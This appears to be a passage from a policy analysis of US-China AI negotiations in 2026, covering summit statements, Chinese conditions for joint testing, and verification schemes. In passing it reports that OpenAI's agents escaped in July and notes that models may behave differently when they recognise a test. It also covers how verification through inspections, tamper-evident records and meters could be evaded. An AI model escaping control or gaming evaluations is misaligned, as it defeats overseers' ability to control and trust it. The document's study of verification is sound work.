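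Two months earlier, Trump had wanted to leave AI as it was, with the Justice Department as the only guardrail, so his accepting the word at all is a change. The size of the change is hard to judge because a guardrail could be a ban on AI in nuclear command, a promise to test for biological weapons, or a rule that chatbots be polite. A verifier can't check a rule that nobody has written down, so this outcome is level 1. Euronews reported that Trump repeated his warning about regulation the same day.

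The Chinese readout also includes Trump's remarks on good relations and Taiwan, but none on AI. Xi asked both countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" on AI risks, which is milder than an agreement on guardrails. Beijing could have included what Trump said about AI if it had wanted to hold him to it. Perhaps Chinese officials thought the conversation was too vague to record, or they didn't want anyone to hold Xi to it either.

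### "Humans should always be involved"

The most specific claim about Shenzhen came a day later, on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. The American broadcaster Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The White House published its fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), on the same day as the interview.

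According to AsiaOne, Bessent described the understanding in at least three ways in one interview. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that neither country should begin a "major military operation" unless a human takes part.

These are very different promises. If a general ordered an attack with 5,000 drones and let software on each drone choose what to hit, he would keep the promise in Bessent's last version, because a human launched the operation. He would break the first version each time a drone chose a target. Whether he broke the second would depend on whether one drone strike is a "major military action".

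The last version is the most plausible. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban weapons that pick their own targets. If Trump had agreed to the first version, he would have given up options that his military has spent years developing, and he probably wouldn't have done that in a side conversation that his staff left out of the record. Under the last version, neither country would have to give anything up, since no government plans to let a computer start a war.

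The understanding is also weaker than the one reached in Lima in 2024, where both governments published the same sentence about nuclear weapons. It is broader because it applies to military action in general, but "involved" is a lower standard than Lima's "control", and only one of the two governments has described the new understanding.

Bessent may have taken a more general statement to be about the military. Xi said in Shenzhen that AI should always remain under human control, and Trump may have agreed. If so, Bessent was sincere, Beijing left nothing out of its account, and there is no separate military agreement. The dispute over the name "super intelligence" is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because there too the Americans announced an agreement that Beijing never wrote down. However, China has called for human control of weapons in its own documents, so it has no obvious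 reason to deny Bessent's version.

Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. The new channel seems to be meant for such incidents, but he is not reported to have said whether Washington had used it or whether it was working yet.

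The understanding is at level 1 and contains no duty to report. Outsiders would find even the narrower Lima promise very hard to check. If the two governments wanted to strengthen the understanding, they could start by publishing one agreed sentence, as they did in 2024.

### Miami, December

Trump and Xi's fourth meeting of 2026 was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf club near Miami. In May, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) had predicted all four meetings. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the two leaders were expected to address the promised tariff cuts and the trade truce, which runs out in January. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

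As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced any AI agenda items for Miami. Trade has come first at every meeting so far, and AI has advanced when the same negotiators had time for it. The two governments could make some progress without a new agreement by publishing a definition of an incident, a list of what a warning must contain, and the names of the offices that will take calls.

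## On what terms has Beijing said it would accept joint testing?

The texts from the 2026 summits don't mention joint testing. The idea comes from *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease"), a commentary that 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) published on 30 August 2026, three weeks before the September talks in New York. Yuyuan Tantian is a CCTV-linked social media account that had told Chinese buyers a year earlier that they were free to refuse Nvidia's H20 chip.

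Most of the commentary attacks Anthropic, mainly over its programming tool, Claude Code. More than a month earlier, China's industry ministry had warned that the tool could send users' locations and identities to remote servers without their consent. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) added complaints that programmers had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. One programmer found in January that the tool was contacting a website every few seconds. Others found that it passed on the names of websites before the user gave permission.

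The writers also complained that Trump's June order on testing was weaker in its final text than in its first draft. They argued that an American government that lets its own companies behave like this has no right to define safety for everyone else. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), they called American proposals for "control" an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies".

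### The two conditions

Yuyuan Tantian wanted the two countries to separate "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition", and said "all participating parties" must draw that line jointly. It also wanted the United States to show that its rules bind American companies before asking anything of Chinese ones.

A model that can shut down a hospital's computers is clearly a security threat, and one that writes ordinary software more cheaply than Claude is clearly commercial competition. But a model that is very good at writing software is usually good at breaking into it too. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, raised both kinds of concern. White House officials complained that its developer had copied American models, which Beijing would call a commercial dispute, while American and British testers examined its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Negotiators would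 have more success sorting individual abilities into security and commercial matters than sorting whole models.

Drawing the line jointly also gives each government a veto over what is tested. If Beijing said a certain hacking ability was only a matter of competition, nobody would test for it.

China itself has trouble separating security from competition. According to an article by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, posted by its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), China's national vulnerability database classed a flaw in Claude as an implanted backdoor, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. An American negotiator could reasonably ask whether security or competition motivated those decisions. The complaints about Claude Code concern privacy and data security, and most would be hard to describe as threats of serious harm.

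The condition on American companies is more detailed. The United States "must first prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies", according to a translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs that the Center for American Progress quotes. Under this condition, the United States should investigate firms like Anthropic, publish the "purposes, scope, and rules of their identification mechanisms", and submit them to third-party audits before it asks China to restrict model releases and disclose risks.

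"Identification mechanisms" probably means how Claude Code works out who and where its users are. Anthropic has a reason to identify them, because it barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025. It isn't clear whether the auditors would examine the companies or only these mechanisms. An auditor who examined only the mechanisms could establish that the tool sends a user's time zone to a server in America, but not whether the model can help design a pathogen.

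The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of this condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over its agents' escape in July, Washington kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and Illinois will require independent audits. The think tank adds that the administration's unpublished testing framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so American models face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do.

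This is too generous, because Yuyuan Tantian asked for published rules, while the federal framework is secret and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. But China would do no better by the same standard. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year (cited in Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*).

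### "Joint testing and possible regulation"

Yuyuan Tantian raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of "capabilities that could genuinely cause serious harm". The Center for American Progress treats this as a Chinese proposal and suggests a working group to find out what it means.

Joint testing could mean several things. Suppose the two governments want to know whether AI models can break into hospital networks. They could design a test together and each run it on its own country's models without showing anyone the scores, which would be level 3 on the six-step scale. Exchanging the scores or running the test together on the same model would be level 4. If a developer refused to let an unreleased model leave its servers, foreign testers would have to go to the developer, which is close to level 5.

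The word "capabilities" also matters, because joint tests of capabilities would do little to verify the hypothetical limit of 10²⁶ training operations. A model's hacking score is a poor guide to how many operations went into training it, since developers keep learning to get more out of the same computing power. The tests would, however, catch a small model that had become dangerous by training on a larger model's outputs, which the limit would miss.

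The two governments would also reverse the order of an arms control treaty, in which governments agree on a limit and then verify compliance. Here they would test first and then decide whether they need a rule. The tests would assess risk, and would become verification only if a rule followed. If the two governments agreed, say, that nobody may publish the weights of a model that scores above 60 on the hospital test, they could use the same test to check whether a published model was over the limit.

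China would probably gain more than the United States from joint testing of models. American officials can already download and test many leading Chinese models without asking anyone. Chinese officials can't do that with Anthropic's Mythos. Bloomberg reports that they worry about its use as a weapon against China and ask why Anthropic won't give China access for normal purposes. Washington knows less about Chinese data centres and unreleased models, and Yuyuan Tantian offered nothing on data centres.

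### How official is the commentary?

Bloomberg describes Yuyuan Tantian as an account that often signals official thinking, and the Center for American Progress says that many people read the post as Beijing's conditions for the September talks. But a social media post carries much less authority than a minister's speech or an editorial in the *People's Daily*. This helps Beijing because nobody in the government has to defend the post. Chinese diplomats could have taken up joint testing if Washington had liked the idea, or said the post was only a commentary if Washington had dismissed it.

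On 1 June the *People's Daily* also published a commentary on AI cooperation with the United States. It opened warmly, but the consultancy Trivium China titled its summary *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026). The Party's newspaper therefore gave some support to a broad demand for conditions, but this doesn't show that it backed joint testing.

Named officials have been much vaguer. On 24 July the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said only that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). In mid-September the ministry responded to a call by Anthropic's CEO for Washington to curb China's AI capabilities, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).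 That reply fits the commentary's hostility to Anthropic, but it contains no offer of joint testing.

After the Washington summit, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the new dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). He also wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, which fits poorly with tests run by two governments.

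Wang Yi's remarks of 23 October carry the most weight because he is foreign minister and a member of the Politburo. Xinhua reported him as saying that the two countries had "the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI together, and that guarding against risks was not enough without cooperation on global rules and standards. Like Yuyuan Tantian, he wanted the two countries to work out the rules jointly. Neither he nor the spokespeople mentioned joint testing or audits of American companies, so the demand for audits has no more official backing than the offer of joint testing.

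Beijing's conduct suggests that the conditions were not firm. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the United States to satisfy the condition on its companies before any "substantive" discussions. Washington didn't publish its framework or order an audit of Anthropic, yet within four weeks Beijing had agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel. Either Chinese leaders dropped the condition, or they never regarded an exchange of views as substantive. In the second case, Beijing could raise the condition again as soon as Americans ask for test results.

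### An opening, or a burden for Washington?

On a hopeful reading, Beijing would accept checks that apply equally to both sides. China's record supports this to some extent, since it objects mostly to one-sided inspection and has let international inspectors into its chemical plants hundreds of times. If Beijing wanted only to block testing, it could have called it interference. In July a source quoted by Quartz (2026) said that China wanted technical rather than political talks on AI, which could involve testers.

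On the other reading, the conditions are a way to make the United States go first and take the blame if nothing happens. They require an investigation, publication and audits from Washington, and nothing comparable from Beijing. The "equally effective" standard can also never be fully met, because there will always be another American company to investigate. Thorbecke attributes the post more to fear than to tactics. She thinks Chinese officials have watched Washington use national security to justify export controls and expect it to use AI safety the same way. Xi had complained about "overstretching the national security concept" when he opened the Shanghai conference in July.

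Beijing's offer may be genuine and also an attempt to get concessions from the United States first. Some evidence would still favour one reading over the other.

| Evidence | If Beijing wants mutual checks | If Beijing wants to shift the burden | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the phrase "joint testing" | Ministers or spokespeople adopt it | It stays with commentators | No named official appears to have used it |
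| Models to test | Beijing names some Chinese ones | Only American models come up | Beijing has named none |
| Who would do the testing | Beijing picks a laboratory and gives it authority | Nobody has the job | No announcement |
| What happens after Washington meets a demand | Talks move on to designing tests | A new demand appears | Washington hasn't tried |

The officials' silence is only weak evidence against a real opening. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that Beijing wants mutual checks or only wants to shift the burden. If Beijing wants mutual checks, she thinks there is still a 50 percent chance that no named official would use the phrase for three months, because governments often leave an idea to commentators until the other side shows interest. If Beijing only wants to shift the burden, she puts that chance at 90 percent. The silence then lowers her estimate of a real opening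 from 50 percent to about 36 percent (0.25 ÷ 0.70), which is little reason to stop asking.

Washington could learn more by making a small offer. The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials brief the Chinese on the escape of OpenAI's agents and take questions. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks that honestly showing what Americans have observed would be "a huge way to influence China". This would partly meet Yuyuan Tantian's condition, and Washington would give up little. The hopeful reading would seem much more plausible if Chinese officials then described an accident at one of their own companies, and less plausible if they asked for an audit of Anthropic's data collection and described nothing.

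### Has Beijing offered any access?

No Chinese official appears to have offered American testers access to a Chinese company, an unreleased model, a data centre or a record of computing use, and Yuyuan Tantian didn't either. Americans can test some Chinese models because the developers chose to publish them, but the developers or Beijing could end that practice at any time.

It is also unclear who would do the testing for China. The obvious candidate is CnAISDA, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it mainly represents China in talks abroad.

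An earlier dispute over audits suggests that Beijing might open company files if Chinese companies would otherwise lose access to American stock exchanges. For more than a decade, China refused to let the American accounting regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspect the Chinese firms that audit companies listed in New York, saying that the audit papers might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would have removed those companies from American exchanges if the refusal continued. The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong reading the papers and questioning staff. That December the board announced that it had received complete access.

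Beijing has accepted scrutiny of its companies' records by a rival's regulator, which goes further than the third-party audits that Yuyuan Tantian wants for Anthropic. But China agreed because its companies stood to lose American investors. It got no right to inspect American auditors in return, and nobody has offered Chinese AI companies a comparable benefit for opening their records.

### What Chinese scholars propose

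Scholars at CISS have said more than officials have. They don't speak for the government, but the centre is close to it. Its founding chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister, and one of its fellows, Zhou Bo, is a retired senior colonel.

Dong Ting, another fellow, published *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* two weeks before the CCTV-linked commentary. He shares its complaint that American safety terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy, used to shield some firms and justify export controls. But he reaches a different conclusion, that the usual advice to rebuild trust first and cooperate afterwards has the order wrong, because Cold War arms control didn't wait for trust. He also concedes that, to Washington, a Chinese safety pledge without outside verification "offers scant reassurance, however sincere it may be".

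Dong would have third parties run repeatable tests before a model's release, looking for the ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge and deceive people. After release, the system would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. One common way to build such a record is to include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. Anyone who alters an old entry changes its fingerprint, so it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Matching fingerprints show that nobody has edited the record, but not that it is complete, because an operator could run a second copy of the model with the logging turned off.

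He acknowledges that testing has limits, because models change quickly, nobody can fully see inside them, and they may behave differently when they recognise a test. A developer could pass an honest test with a model that misbehaves later. He therefore wants verification to be continuous, independent and "jointly designed", and to assume that states might cheat, but he doesn't ask the United States to go first.

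His colleagues ask for less. China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) reports that Sun Chenghao wanted the leaders' meetings to settle which departments are responsible, which incidents require notification, and how often officials and technical experts should meet. Zhou wanted clear conditions for one side to contact the other in a crisis. In May another Tsinghua scholar, quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposed technical exchanges on evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. These proposals are mostly at levels 2 and 3, which is less than joint testing could mean. In the CISS version of her article, Xiao writes that Beijing has not yet set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the Americans to propose most of the topics.

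American specialists aren't much more ambitious. In a survey reported by ChinaTalk, experts rated twelve possible topics for the dialogue. Those who specialise in US–China relations gave only two a better-than-even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software.

### A joint paper on verification

On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, the nonprofit Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), the most direct treatment of the subject by Chinese and Western researchers together. It argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more risks by giving each better grounds to believe that the other was keeping its commitments. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, one of the paper's twelve co-authors, has also written an essay, carried by East View Press, that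 praises China's AI initiatives and warns against AI becoming "a game of the rich countries".

They also examine how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, "AI must remain under human control" is far too vague, but a checkable version might be that no AI agent in a certain data centre works for more than 24 hours without a person's approval.

Shih and colleagues then discuss three approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and treat as complementary. The 24-hour rule shows why a verifier might want all of them:

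- **Oversight** relies on people with permission to look. Inspectors could read the approvals and ask engineers how they decide, but staff might mislead them.
- **Proof** relies on evidence that an outsider can check without trusting whoever supplied it. Dong's tamper-evident records would show that nobody had backdated an approval, but not that every agent was on the record.
- **Infrastructure** means the chips and data centres themselves. Meters could reveal that machines were busy when the record showed no work, but not what they were doing.

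An operator who wanted to hide a forbidden agent would have to fool the inspectors, falsify the records and account for the electricity.

Shih and colleagues also want research on verification tools that both sides trust. Judging by Beijing's reaction to the H20, Chinese officials are unlikely to accept a monitoring device that Americans designed alone. If the two countries developed it together, engineers from each could check it for hidden functions before anyone installed it.

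The paper looks to past cooperation for lessons, and the two countries have tried something similar before. In the 1990s American nuclear weapons laboratories worked with Chinese nuclear scientists on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated the equipment together near Beijing. The exchange collapsed the next year because a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Similar accusations could end joint work on AI, since American officials already accuse Chinese companies of copying models.

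Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing, and discussion with governments and companies. The research itself could face legal obstacles. American engineers might need an export licence to share a monitoring device for advanced chips with Chinese colleagues, and those colleagues would need to know which details of a Chinese data centre they could legally discuss.
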